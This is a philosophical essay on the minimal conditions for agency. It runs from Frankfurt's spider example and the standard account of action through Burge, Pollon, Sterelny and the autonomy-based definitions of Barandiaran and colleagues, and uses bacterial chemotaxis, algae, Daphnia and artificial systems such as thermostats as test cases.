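# Where agency begins: perception, perspective and goal-directedness in animals and artificial systems

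## What is being asked when we ask where agency begins?

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. Adult humans have it and falling stones do not, but philosophers and scientists disagree about many of the cases in between, such as bacteria, insects, infants, thermostats and computer programs. The dispute over where agency begins is about the minimum that a thing must be, or be able to do, for any of its movements to count as an action.

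In a much-used example from *The Problem of Action* (1978, reprinted in a 1988 collection), Harry Frankfurt compares two spiders. One walks along the ground. The other's legs move in a similar way, with similar effect, because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is acting. Frankfurt calls the task of explaining this difference the problem of action, and an account of action must at least be able to tell the two spiders apart.

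The same contrast appears in human life. Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts raising a hand to greet someone with a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. He also finds the contrast in thought, where a person may reason her way to a solution or have it occur to her while her mind wanders. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, uses a film of Buster Keaton to illustrate that how a movement looks does not show whether it is an action, since a deliberate fall can look just like an accidental one. Coordination does not show this either, because a body that someone else swings on a rope can move in a highly coordinated way.

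### The standard account, and the animals it leaves out

Most twentieth-century philosophers who worked on the problem began with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. On this conception, intentional action is fundamental, and anything else a person does counts as action because it is tied to something she does intentionally. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still her action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

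To act intentionally is to act for a reason. Anscombe's test is whether the agent could answer a certain kind of "Why?" question about what she is doing. She need not have rehearsed the answer, but it must be available to her. The answer has the form of a practical syllogism, reasoning in which one premise gives the agent's goal (she wants to read) and another gives her view of how to reach it (she needs the light on).

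Davidson added that a desire and a belief must cause the movement as well as make sense of it. The most persistent difficulty for this causal theory is that the right states can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he believes that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They cause the movement and make sense of it, but he has not acted.

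Animals raise an earlier problem, which is whether they have the relevant beliefs and desires at all. These states have contents that can serve as premises in reasoning, and Davidson held that only creatures with a language have them. On this view, a wolf circling a herd has no reasons in the required sense, and if all action derives from acting for reasons, the wolf is not acting. Anscombe's position is less clear. In a master's thesis on animal action, Castañon Schroder considers whether we can speak of intention in animals if expressing an intention in words is not essential to having one.

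Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, finds the exclusion of animals from agency hard to believe. A lioness acts when she stalks her prey, and so does an ant when it walks home, though neither reflects on its motives or gives reasons. He considers it an empirical question whether birds and fish have intentions with propositional content, the sort that a "that" clause could express, and thinks it highly unlikely that arthropods do. He also doubts that people need such intentions every time they tie their shoelaces. He concludes that an account of agency should cover all its instances, across species.

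According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard theory can reply that it describes one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and is therefore compatible with simpler kinds. This removes the contradiction but leaves the simpler kinds unexplained. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, finds that philosophers who start from intentional action have difficulty giving any positive account of more elementary forms. *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) starts instead from simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects. It treats these as the typical agents, and people as agents only by extension, like countries and corporations.

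### What the spider argument proves

Frankfurt used his spider example to argue against the standard account. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, also by Butterfill, reconstructs the argument as follows. There is a contrast between acting and merely being moved in the lives of spiders, and it is the same contrast as in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in humans either.

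A causal theorist can point out that a boy with strings is the wrong sort of cause, but if she accepts Frankfurt's premises, she cannot name an intention as the right sort of cause for the ordinary walk. So the argument depends on those premises, two of which are open to doubt.

Butterfill is suspicious of the claim that the contrasts are the same. Frankfurt makes it because each contrast separates cases in which purposive behaviour can be attributed to the creature from cases in which it cannot. That likeness is real but abstract, and it might still be intention that makes such behaviour attributable to people and something cruder that makes it attributable to spiders.

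Butterfill once assured students that no amount of research would yield a convincing case for spider intentions, but he now reproduces that claim with "oops!" written next to it. The objection in *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* appeals to *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and takes detours to reach them. If *Portia* does have intentions, one of the premises of Frankfurt's argument is false, though this does little to support Davidson, because *Portia* has no language.

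Frankfurt proposes that action is behaviour whose course an agent guides. He thinks the agent must have control while the movement is happening, but he denies that an action needs a particular kind of causal history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the walking spider directs its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider, which is to get from one place to another.

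This leaves much about guidance unexplained. As Butterfill observes, the threads of a web also guide a spider's steps, so guidance can mark an action only if it belongs to the agent. Buehler adds that it must belong to the whole individual and not to one of its parts. For example, an animal's circulatory system, rather than the animal itself, transports nutrients. Similarly, when someone picks up an apple, her motor system computes how far each finger should bend, and many of those computations don't belong to her as a whole individual. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) judges the later theories built on Frankfurt's idea to be problematic and turns to Anscombe for help. It seems fair to treat guidance as a name for what a successful account would have to explain.

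### Two problems and two approaches

The spider example assumes that a spider can act at all. Wong therefore separates the problem of action from what he calls the problem of agenthood. The problem of action is to distinguish behaviour that exercises a system's agency from behaviour that merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is to determine whether the system can act. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is action, so the problem of agenthood comes first. Philosophers could skip this problem while they wrote about healthy adults, whose agency nobody seriously doubted, but they can no longer skip it when they write about infants, animals distantly related to us, and machines.

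The two problems are easy to confuse. An engineer can distinguish a thermostat that switches on because the room has cooled from one that switches on because of a short circuit, which looks like the contrast between the two spiders. But being able to draw this distinction does not show that the thermostat is active, in any substantial sense, when it responds to the cooling. Wong makes this point about a similar case, a computer that produces one output through learning and another through a glitch. Deciding whether a system is an agent also requires some idea of what its actions would be, so researchers have to move back and forth between the two problems.

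Wong also distinguishes an architectural approach to agenthood from a behavioural one. The architectural approach is like a physiologist's. It starts with systems that are clearly agents, looks for the inner organisation that makes them so, and extrapolates. Very different theories share this method:

- Anscombe and Davidson require a faculty of reason.
- The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in a tradition that runs through physiology, looks to control by the central nervous system, in contrast with the inflexible reflex.
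- Tyler Burge looks for coordination by the individual's central capacities, which he finds even in some single cells and calls primitive agency.
- Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues look to the self-maintaining organisation of living things, which theorists call autonomy.

The behavioural approach resembles that of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and can only watch it and interact with it. Wong includes Alan Turing's test and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance in this approach. In Turing's test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human through conversation. The intentional stance is the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

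Researchers who extrapolate from familiar architectures may rule out an agent because it is built differently, while those who judge by behaviour see agency too readily. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people ascribe it even to moving geometric shapes. Wong wants both kinds of evidence. He thinks that people would stop attributing agency to a system, however well its behaviour supported the attribution, if they learned that no plausible internal mechanism lay behind that behaviour. Most people probably would, but someone who thinks that agency is nothing more than predictable patterns of behaviour has less reason to, so the test is not neutral in the dispute about what agency is.

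### What agency is, when it arose, and when to attribute it

"Where does agency begin?" can be a question about what agency consists in, when it first evolved, or when an observer is justified in attributing it. Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on another. A fossil might date the first animals with image-forming eyes, but it could not show that acting requires perceiving. Heider and Simmel's experiment with moving shapes is evidence of how people attribute agency, not of what agency is. Artificial systems make these questions even more distinct. Wong notes that engineers can build architectures with no biological precedent, and if such a system acts, its agency falls outside the evolutionary sequence.

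The main question here is what agency consists in. The other two matter where they bear on it.

### Some terms

A goal is an end state toward which behaviour tends, whether or not the system represents it. When a houseplant bends toward the window, the goal is more light on its leaves, even if nothing in the plant represents light. An objective is a goal that the system represents or otherwise holds. Someone who wants coffee, finds the tin empty and sets off for the shop has coffee as an objective. A target is the particular object at which an agent directs an action, such as the cup she reaches for once the coffee is made.

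Sensing is responding to a stimulus in a way that carries information about it, without representing an object. A street lamp that comes on at dusk senses the fading light. Perception, as Burge uses the term, is sensory representation of particular things as having certain properties. A representation is an internal state that can be accurate or inaccurate. A person who watches a friend walk away, for example, sees her as staying the same size, although her image on the viewer's retina shrinks. According to a review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he regards the line between sensation and perception as a "cut in nature", though he grants that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision.

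A perspective is the way the world is presented to, or matters to, one individual from its own position. The same staircase is a way up for an adult and a barrier for a toddler. Whether a perspective requires representation or consciousness is disputed.

### The proposed starting points

Fulda defends an ecological account on which agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer, such as feeding or hiding. He argues that bacteria have this capacity without having cognition. Buehler describes a family of goal-based accounts on which a movement is an action if a state that represents a goal causes it. The state may be image-like, of a sort that a perceiving animal could have, and Buehler cites the philosopher Alfred Mele for allowing such states.

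| Where agency begins | What it takes | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Life | A self-maintaining organism regulates its exchanges with its surroundings so as to stay alive | Barandiaran and colleagues |
| Response to affordances | The organism responds to what its surroundings offer it, without cognition | Fulda |
| Whole-organism behaviour | Coordinated behaviour issues from the individual's central capacities, without perception | Burge |
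| Perception | An image-like representation of a goal, such as perceiving a target could supply, causes the movement | Mele, in Buehler's survey |
| Flexible pursuit of goals | A central nervous system controls behaviour flexibly, where a reflex would be fixed | Tomasello |
| Reasons | A belief and a desire, available only to creatures with language, cause the movement and make sense of it | Davidson |

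The order is rough. The three lowest proposals all count at least some single-celled organisms as agents, and differ mainly on why. Dennett's view has no row because it makes agency depend on whether the intentional stance is an appropriate way to make sense of a system's behaviour, which can be true at any level of complexity.

Where agency begins affects how biologists explain the behavior of simple organisms. Fulda thinks that if agency presupposes cognition, biologists must treat bacteria as either mere automata or full-blown thinkers, and he finds that neither description fits. In the theory of action, if agency begins in simple organisms, intention and reasons belong to a special, late form of action and cannot define action in general. The starting point also matters morally, at least to anyone who argues that agency gives a creature some claim to moral consideration. With Davidson's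 starting point, that argument covers only creatures with language, whereas with Barandiaran's it also covers bacteria. Many people would take the inclusion of bacteria as a reason to doubt either the starting point or the argument.

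## Can a single cell act without perceiving anything?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward food. Biologists call movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis, and they understand it in *E. coli* almost molecule by molecule. That makes it possible to check each step for anything that represents the food.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella, each with its own motor. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight line. This movement, called a run, typically lasts about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then starts another run in a new, largely random direction.

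A gradient affects only how soon the cell next tumbles, and the cell never steers toward the food. If the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate has been rising during a run, the tumble tends to come later than usual, whereas a run with falling concentration ends after roughly the normal time.

A small calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and each run is equally likely to go up the gradient or down it. On average, runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds and cover 30 micrometres, while runs down it last 1 second and cover 20. One of each therefore leaves the cell 10 micrometres higher. With a tumble of 0.1 seconds after each run, the whole sequence takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell's net speed is about 3.7 micrometres per second. In a minute it climbs about 220 micrometres, more than a hundred times its own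 length, although half its runs go down the gradient. Real cells swim in three dimensions and many runs go mostly sideways, but the principle is the same.

For this to work, the length of a run has to depend on whether the concentration is rising. The cell's receptors, most of which sit in clusters at its ends, bind attractant molecules. When little attractant is bound, the receptors keep an enzyme active, and the enzyme attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY carrying phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When more attractant binds, the enzyme becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

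Without adaptation of its receptors, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could not respond to a further rise in attractant. Other enzymes adapt the receptors by adding small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to those whose activity is low and removing tags from those whose activity is high, which brings the activity back to its usual level. Because tagging is slower than binding, the amount of bound attractant reflects the present concentration, while the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier. The tumbling rate depends on the difference between the two, in effect a comparison of roughly the last second with the three seconds or so before it. In a uniform solution, however rich, the difference fades and the cell goes back to tumbling about once a second.

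Nothing in this sequence represents an object or a place. Even if the gradient comes from a speck of decaying food, no state of the cell stands for the speck, its distance or its direction. The cell would do the same if an experimenter had made the gradient with a pipette. It will even climb a gradient of a chemical it cannot digest, if the chemical fits its receptors.

Some philosophers would find representation here, perhaps in the methyl groups, which carry information about the recent past. Simon Pollon, in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), cites Ruth Millikan as holding that single-celled organisms have the most elementary representational capacities. In *Perception* (2014), Burge distinguishes notions of representation based on information, causation or function from the one he thinks psychology needs, in which a representational state is by nature capable of being accurate or inaccurate.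 Chemotaxis may involve representation in Millikan's sense, but the explanation above works without treating any state of the cell as accurate or inaccurate.

### Burge's primitive agency

Whether the bacterium acts is a separate question. Burge argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that primitive agency requires no representation. He thinks philosophers "hyper-intellectualize" agency when they demand beliefs, desires or intentions for every action. In his view, primitive agency probably extends to amoebae and to *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating the fine hairs on its surface.

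According to Pollon, Burge's account starts from the examples of eating, swimming, navigating, mating and caring for young, which Burge considers active by nature, whatever creature does them. He says they are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism, issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities". He does not offer this as a definition, and he expects borderline cases.

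The phrase about central capacities excludes two sorts of event. The first belongs only to a part of the animal. A muscle spasm or a tiny jump of the eye happens in a person, and Burge does not count it as behaviour. The second is behaviour that belongs to the whole animal but is passive. Shivering, coughing and sneezing are useful, and we say that the animal coughs, but Burge thinks that peripheral systems normally produce them without the animal's central capacities. (Someone who coughs to attract attention is acting.) A deer that freezes in the headlights is also passive, because freezing shuts down its central capacities.

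Burge uses *Paramecium* to test whether the same distinction can be drawn in a creature without a nervous system. When it eats, the whole cell rotates so that the opening of its gullet faces the food. The gullet also expands, but only that part of the cell does so. Burge contrasts eating with the transfer of proteins through the cell's membranes, which does not engage the unified behaviour of the whole organism. Digestion does not engage it either, since it is a process that goes on inside the cell.

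By the same reasoning, *E. coli* acts when it climbs a nutrient gradient, because its runs and tumbles move the whole cell and help it feed. Sugar passing through its membrane doesn't count as an action, because it involves only part of the cell. The cell's movement counts even though the direction of each run is random, since the length of each run depends on the cell's surroundings in a way that helps it reach food.

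Such behaviour can go well or badly, even though the cell has no idea of what it is trying to do, because the behaviour is subject to what Burge calls natural norms. These standards apply to a creature even if neither it nor anyone else is aware of them. They come from the function of the behaviour, which for Burge means its contribution to the creature's surviving long enough to reproduce. A *Paramecium* that turned its gullet away from the food would be eating badly. An *E. coli* that swims toward a chemical it cannot digest fails by the standard of feeding, even though all its machinery is working normally. A stone's fall has no such function, so these norms do not apply to it.

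Natural norms allow a cell to have a goal without having an objective, but they are not enough to identify agency, since a heart can also pump badly. The account still needs the condition about central capacities to explain why swimming is the cell's own action but pumping is not the animal's.

On this view, agency is older than perception. *Perception* identifies certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, as the simplest animals known to perceive in Burge's sense. Single-celled organisms were swimming and feeding long before arthropods existed. Finding perception in a simpler animal could change the estimate of when perception evolved, but it would not affect Burge's main claim that acting does not require perceiving.

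### Can anyone find a cell's central capacities?

Pollon accepts that some creatures that represent nothing are probably agents, but he objects that Burge has not said what makes their behaviour action. Being useful and belonging to the whole organism are not enough, since coughs have both features without being actions. The distinction between action and other behaviour therefore depends entirely on "central behavioural capacities", and Pollon argues that nobody can say what these are in a cell.

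Burge suggests that, in larger animals, central processes are roughly those the central nervous system controls. Pollon looks for something similar in a cell. The obvious candidate is the nucleus, but it regulates almost everything a cell does by switching genes on and off, so almost every process would count as an action. Counting only what the nucleus controls directly would exclude swimming, which in many algae depends on light sensors and electrical gates in the cell's membrane. The membrane and the cell's internal skeleton are no better as candidates, because they help control the transport of materials as well as swimming, and they do not directly control reproduction by division, which Pollon treats as the cell's counterpart of mating. He concludes that control in a cell is spread over many parts, with no centre of the kind Burge's comparison needs.

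He then argues that the comparison fails for large animals too. The brain stem, which controls coughing, and the hypothalamus, which controls shivering, are both parts of the central nervous system. To exclude them, Burge would have to restrict central capacities to something like the cerebral hemispheres. Much of what the hemispheres do depends on perception and other representations, so the account would become the kind of theory Burge set out to avoid, and it would no longer cover cells.

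One way to avoid these problems is to let the examples decide. Burge doubts that there is an independent criterion for whole-individual agency, and says that an amoeba's eating counts for as much as anything about its central capacities. Pollon replies that this makes the account impossible to refute. Whatever biologists discover about cells, Burge can say that the examples are right and that something explains them. Even his opponents could accept his list of examples. A philosopher who thinks that all action requires beliefs and desires could agree that eating is an action but say that an amoeba only appears to eat in the relevant sense.

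These two criticisms are not quite consistent as Pollon presents them. If the nucleus and the central nervous system give the wrong results, then the account was testable on those readings, and it failed. It becomes untestable only when Burge relies on his examples instead. So I think the objection is better put as a dilemma, in which the account is either definite and false or too indefinite to test. To answer it, Burge has to find a definite reading that gives the right results.

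He can look for one by giving up the search for a central organ. Burge never says that a single part must control every action, as Pollon acknowledges, and *E. coli* has no nucleus anyway. A capacity could be central because it brings together signals from different sources and sets the movement of the whole body accordingly. In *E. coli*, the system that ends in CheY fits this description, since several kinds of receptor feed into it and it acts on all the motors. Bacteria that lack CheY still take in food, grow, divide and swim, but they almost never tumble and cannot climb a gradient. Removing CheY therefore removes the coordination of the cell's movement but leaves its housekeeping intact, which is roughly the line that Burge wanted to draw between a *Paramecium*'s eating and its protein transfer. The proposal would fail if, in most cells, nothing that coordinated movement could be separated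 from what ran digestion.

On this reading, Burge still has to explain why coughing is passive in animals, since a cough is coordinated too. It takes many muscles working in the right order, and the brain stem organises them. The problem is less pressing for cells, because it is hard to name anything a bacterium does that resembles a cough. Pollon objects that action and behaviour would then be the same thing in cells, whereas Burge wanted action to be the narrower class. But action can be narrower than behaviour across all living things even if the two are the same in cells.

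Appealing to the examples is a weaker reply, because whether a *Paramecium* acts when it swims is the point in dispute. Our use of "swim" for both the cell and a fish is little evidence that the cell acts, since we also say that rivers run. Pollon has shown that Burge leaves the central term of his account unexplained, but not that it has no workable explanation.

### Sterelny's detection systems

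Pollon also examines a more definite proposal about the simplest agents, made by the philosopher Kim Sterelny in 2003. Sterelny starts from what he calls a detection system, a mechanism that responds in one specific way to one feature of the surroundings when it registers one specific signal. A cockroach flees from a toad because wind-sensitive hairs on its body register the gust of air ahead of the toad's strike. Ants remove dead nestmates from the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off, and in a 1958 experiment they also dragged out living ants that had the acid on them. Sterelny counts bacteria that follow chemical gradients as another example.

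Sterelny thinks that more sophisticated agents evolved from systems like these because signals can mislead. Some predatory fireflies, for instance, imitate the mating signal of the species they eat. An animal that relies on two signals is harder to fool than one that relies on a single signal, so natural selection favours "robust tracking", his term for using several signals to control one response. Later, the link between signals and responses loosened further, to the point that humans can respond to almost any feature of the world with almost any behaviour.

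Pollon first objects that the supposedly simplest type is a mixture. In the bacterium, the chemical that starts the response also guides it, whereas the gust of air starts the cockroach's turn but sight and touch help guide the run that follows. Sterelny even includes birds that use long-term memory to find food they have hidden, a capacity that evolved much later than chemical sensing. A starting point for the evolution of agency should not include capacities that evolved later.

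The second objection is to Sterelny's claim that these systems are everywhere. Pollon traces Sterelny's confidence to the work of Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, who founded the modern study of animal behaviour. They described fixed action patterns, which are stereotyped sequences of movement that run to completion once a particular stimulus triggers them. Later researchers found that many of the classic cases, including pecking in pigeons and courtship in birds, vary more than this description allows and respond to more than one stimulus. Pollon accepts that some responses are rigid but denies that they are typical.

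Chemotaxis fits Sterelny's description imperfectly. *E. coli* adapts to the aspartate around it, so no concentration has a fixed effect. The same concentration lengthens a run if the cell has just come from water with less aspartate, but not if it has come from water with more. A defender of the description could reply that the signal is the change in concentration, which does have a regular effect. But several receptors act on the same set of motors, so a run depends on more than one chemical at once.

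### Moving to the best overall place

Pollon's alternative starts from this mixing of influences. He proposes that the most basic kind of agency is the ability to move oneself toward the place that best meets several, often competing, needs overall. He calls this utopic behaviour. An organism may have it with or without representations. His main evidence comes from two species that biologists use as models for many others.

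*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled green alga about eight micrometres across. It needs light for photosynthesis, but too much light can kill it. It has a light-sensitive eyespot on one side and two flagella at the front. It rotates about twice a second as it swims along a corkscrew path, so the eyespot scans the water around it. When moderate light strikes the eyespot, the flagellum on that side beats less strongly and the cell veers toward the light. It corrects its course a little on each rotation until it is heading for the source. A sudden bright flash makes it swim backward for about 600 milliseconds, and after a stronger flash it also turns and swims away.

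Pollon argues that the same light can attract or repel the alga, so its responses need not come from separate detection systems for dim and bright light. An intensity that repels a cell that has been in the dark may attract one that has been in the light for some time, because the cell's sensitivity adjusts. In a pond, where moving water constantly changes the light, the alga's path looks like a random walk with a slight overall tendency toward the light, much like the path of *E. coli* up a gradient.

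Light is a single factor with a best level somewhere in the middle, so adjusting to brightness doesn't by itself show that the cell balances different needs. Other findings that Pollon cites are more relevant. The alga's predators release chemicals into the water that strengthen its movement toward light. The algae then gather near the surface, where the predators have more trouble swimming among them. Similar single-celled swimmers respond to temperature, acidity, oxygen, carbon dioxide and phosphate, and where they go depends on the combination. Pollon notes comparable results for *E. coli*.

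One of those predators is his second species, *Daphnia pulex*, a crustacean 0.2 to 3 millimetres long. It has a nervous system and a compound eye, so it can show whether the pattern extends to more complex creatures, but not what a single cell can do. Its eye registers the colour and intensity of light but almost no spatial detail. *Daphnia* sinks by day and rises at dusk. Increasing blue light makes it sink, and reddening light makes it rise to the surface, where its food is.

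Here too, a simple pairing of signals and responses does not explain the behaviour. Young fish hunt *Daphnia* near the surface, and *Daphnia* sinks further when the water carries the fish's chemical traces. But the fish hunt it for only six or seven weeks, and its daily migration continues afterwards over shorter distances, because sinking also protects it from ultraviolet light. Deeper water is cold, which slows growth and can kill, and it contains predatory midge larvae, whose chemical traces drive *Daphnia* back up. Starving animals stay near the surface despite the fish. The depth at which a *Daphnia* settles is a compromise among all these factors.

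Two species are a small sample, even if biologists treat them as representative. But the account can be tested in a way that Burge's could not, since it would be weakened if most simple organisms turned out to respond to only one thing at a time. Although Pollon offers it as a rival, it could also help Burge, because an organism whose various needs jointly adjust a single movement of its whole body has what deserves to be called a central capacity. A cough would not show such a capacity, because an irritated airway triggers it more or less regardless of the animal's other needs.

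Pollon's account is weakest when applied to human action. He separates action from other behaviour by requiring a change of location, and he wants human action to belong to the same category as the swimming of algae. Walking to the fridge for a drink fits this account, but raising a hand to greet a friend does not obviously fit, because the person who waves stays where she is. The same is true of answering a question or doing a sum in her head. A defender could widen "place" to cover any improvement in the organism's situation, but then it would be unclear why coughing doesn't count as action, since a clear airway is also an improvement. It seems better to read Pollon as describing one widespread form of simple agency than as stating what all action has in common.

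Neither Pollon's nor Burge's account relies on perception to explain why a cell's movement can succeed or fail, but both assume that the cell has needs. A fixed-volume research balloon also settles at a height that depends on several factors, such as its weight, its size and the air temperature. But the balloon has no needs, so no height is better or worse for it, whereas an alga will die in the wrong light.

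## Does being alive make a system an agent?

Some theorists think that agency begins with needs, which an alga has but a balloon doesn't. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a definition. They wrote for people who build robots and simulated creatures, and who often called them agents without explaining what made them agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description they hope nobody will dispute, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Each is necessary, and they find it hard to imagine a system that met all three and was not an agent. A candle flame, a cell and a thermostat make good test cases. They discuss only the cell, but their definition is exact enough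 to apply to the other two.

### The three conditions

Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a grouping that does not depend on anyone's interests, and find it in a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down on its own.

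A cell meets the definition of an individual because its enzymes make the materials of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. A thermostat does not meet it, because its parts do not keep one another going. Its switch could be taken out and left in a drawer for a year and would still be a switch. A candle flame is harder to classify. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too, so by the letter of the definition the flame seems to be an individual, even though it has no membrane.

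Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. This might seem to mean that the system supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still doing something. Nor will it always help to look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same course, apart from a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. In slightly simplified notation:

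```
dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q
```

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. The first two lines are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions that shape the interaction, and p for those the system can alter. The diver's contact with the rock belongs to p. The rock holds her up at the edge until she pushes off with her legs. The third line describes only this push, which ends the contact and leaves her to fall under gravity.

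*E. coli* modulates its interaction with the water when it lengthens a run, because this changes which chemical concentrations it meets next. It does not modulate anything when water seeps through its membrane, so the definition makes a system an agent in only some of its exchanges with its surroundings. A thermostat also seems to modulate its interaction with the room, since it turns on the boiler and so changes how the room affects it.

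The flame burns wax and air at a rate that depends on its size and heat, but the first two lines already cover that. When the wax runs low, the flame does nothing different to get more. (The plaited wick of a modern candle curls over as it burns, so its tip burns away and the flame stays at a convenient height, but the candlemaker put that regulator there.) This verdict is not entirely firm. As Barandiaran and colleagues admit, the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition in p or as another variable, so someone could probably write equations in which a flame does show modulation.

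Normativity requires that a system's behaviour can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it cannot succeed or fail by any standard of her own. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own need for warmth sets the standard, but the warming is not the kitten's action because the mother does it.

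A thermostat regulates temperature to a standard of, say, 20 degrees, but the householder chose that standard, and the thermostat is no worse off if the heating fails. A flame needs fuel and oxygen to keep burning, but it doesn't regulate its supply of either. Only the bacterium meets all three conditions, because when it swims up a gradient of food, it feeds the processes that build and power its flagella.

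### Why a cell's goals are supposed to be its own

The argument for these conditions owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas. Unlike a stone, a cell lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself from materials it takes in, which Di Paolo calls precariousness. Some things a cell might do would keep it alive and others would kill it, so there is a difference between what it is doing and what it has to do, whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat's owner can change what counts as success by turning a dial, but nobody can decide that a starving bacterium is doing well. So, the argument goes, the cell has something at stake, and its goals are its own. If this is right, a cell can have a goal without representing anything, because depending on the goal is enough to have it.

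The last step is open to doubt. Even if a thing will cease to exist unless certain processes continue, it is not obvious why their continuing would be good for it. A flame also lasts only while its processes sustain one another, but few people think that a draught is bad for it.

The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), distinguish cells from flames by what their processes maintain. They call something a constraint if it channels a process without being used up, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Constraints still wear out over longer periods. In a cell, the processes that replace each constraint are controlled by other constraints, which also need replacing. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence closure. A flame lacks closure because it does not rebuild the wick that channels its wax.

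Within such a system, they define agency as the work of constraints that act on the system's exchanges with its surroundings. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Moreno stresses that organisms can change the conditions they live in as well as detect them, even if only by moving somewhere with different conditions. Closure clearly distinguishes a cell from a flame, but it does less to explain why the cell's more elaborate form of dependence should give it a stake in anything.

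In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo had identified another gap. Earlier theorists of self-production, or autopoiesis, had argued that events have meaning for a living thing because some preserve its organisation and others destroy it. But self-maintenance is all or nothing. Suppose a simple cell dies when its internal salt level reaches 10 units. It is maintaining itself at both 6 units and 9, so by that standard it is no worse off at 9. Even a cell that can survive a wide range of salt levels might have no way of treating one survivable level as worse than another.

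Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether its state is moving toward or away from the limit of what it can survive, and acts to slow or reverse any movement toward that limit. A cell is adaptive if it starts pumping out salt when the level rises past 8 and stops when the level is falling. It responds differently to a rise and a fall at the same level, and for Di Paolo this is what makes things go better or worse for the cell itself. Adaptivity also gives an action a beginning, when the cell senses the bad trend, and an end, when the corrective mechanism switches off.

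The 2009 definition requires adaptivity, which means that an agent must change its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of the processes that make it up. *E. coli* poses a problem for this requirement because it also swims toward chemicals it cannot digest, which does nothing to maintain the cell. If the requirement applied to each occasion separately, the bacterium would be acting when it swam toward sugar but not when the same machinery took it toward an indigestible chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they say that an agent's regulation can fail.

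So the requirement must concern what such behaviour usually does. Something must then determine which cases are usual. The obvious candidate is the evolutionary history that gave the cell its receptors, but the definition doesn't include that history. One way to avoid this problem is to count only chemotaxis that depends on the cell's own metabolism, the kind Barandiaran and colleagues give as their example. *E. coli* has some sensitivity to its own energy supply, but much of its chemotaxis works without that sensitivity.

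*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne 2025) discusses an even more awkward example, the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. They mate so frantically in the breeding season that they sicken and die soon afterwards, but they live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. If the norm is the animal's own survival, almost every male fails by mating this way. The mating counts as a success if the norm includes leaving offspring, as it does for Burge, but that success doesn't preserve the male's own existence.

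Mossio and others have replied that parents and offspring belong to a single self-maintaining organisation that extends across generations. This preserves the norm, but what is at stake is now the male's whole line rather than the male alone, so it is less clear that the goal is his own.

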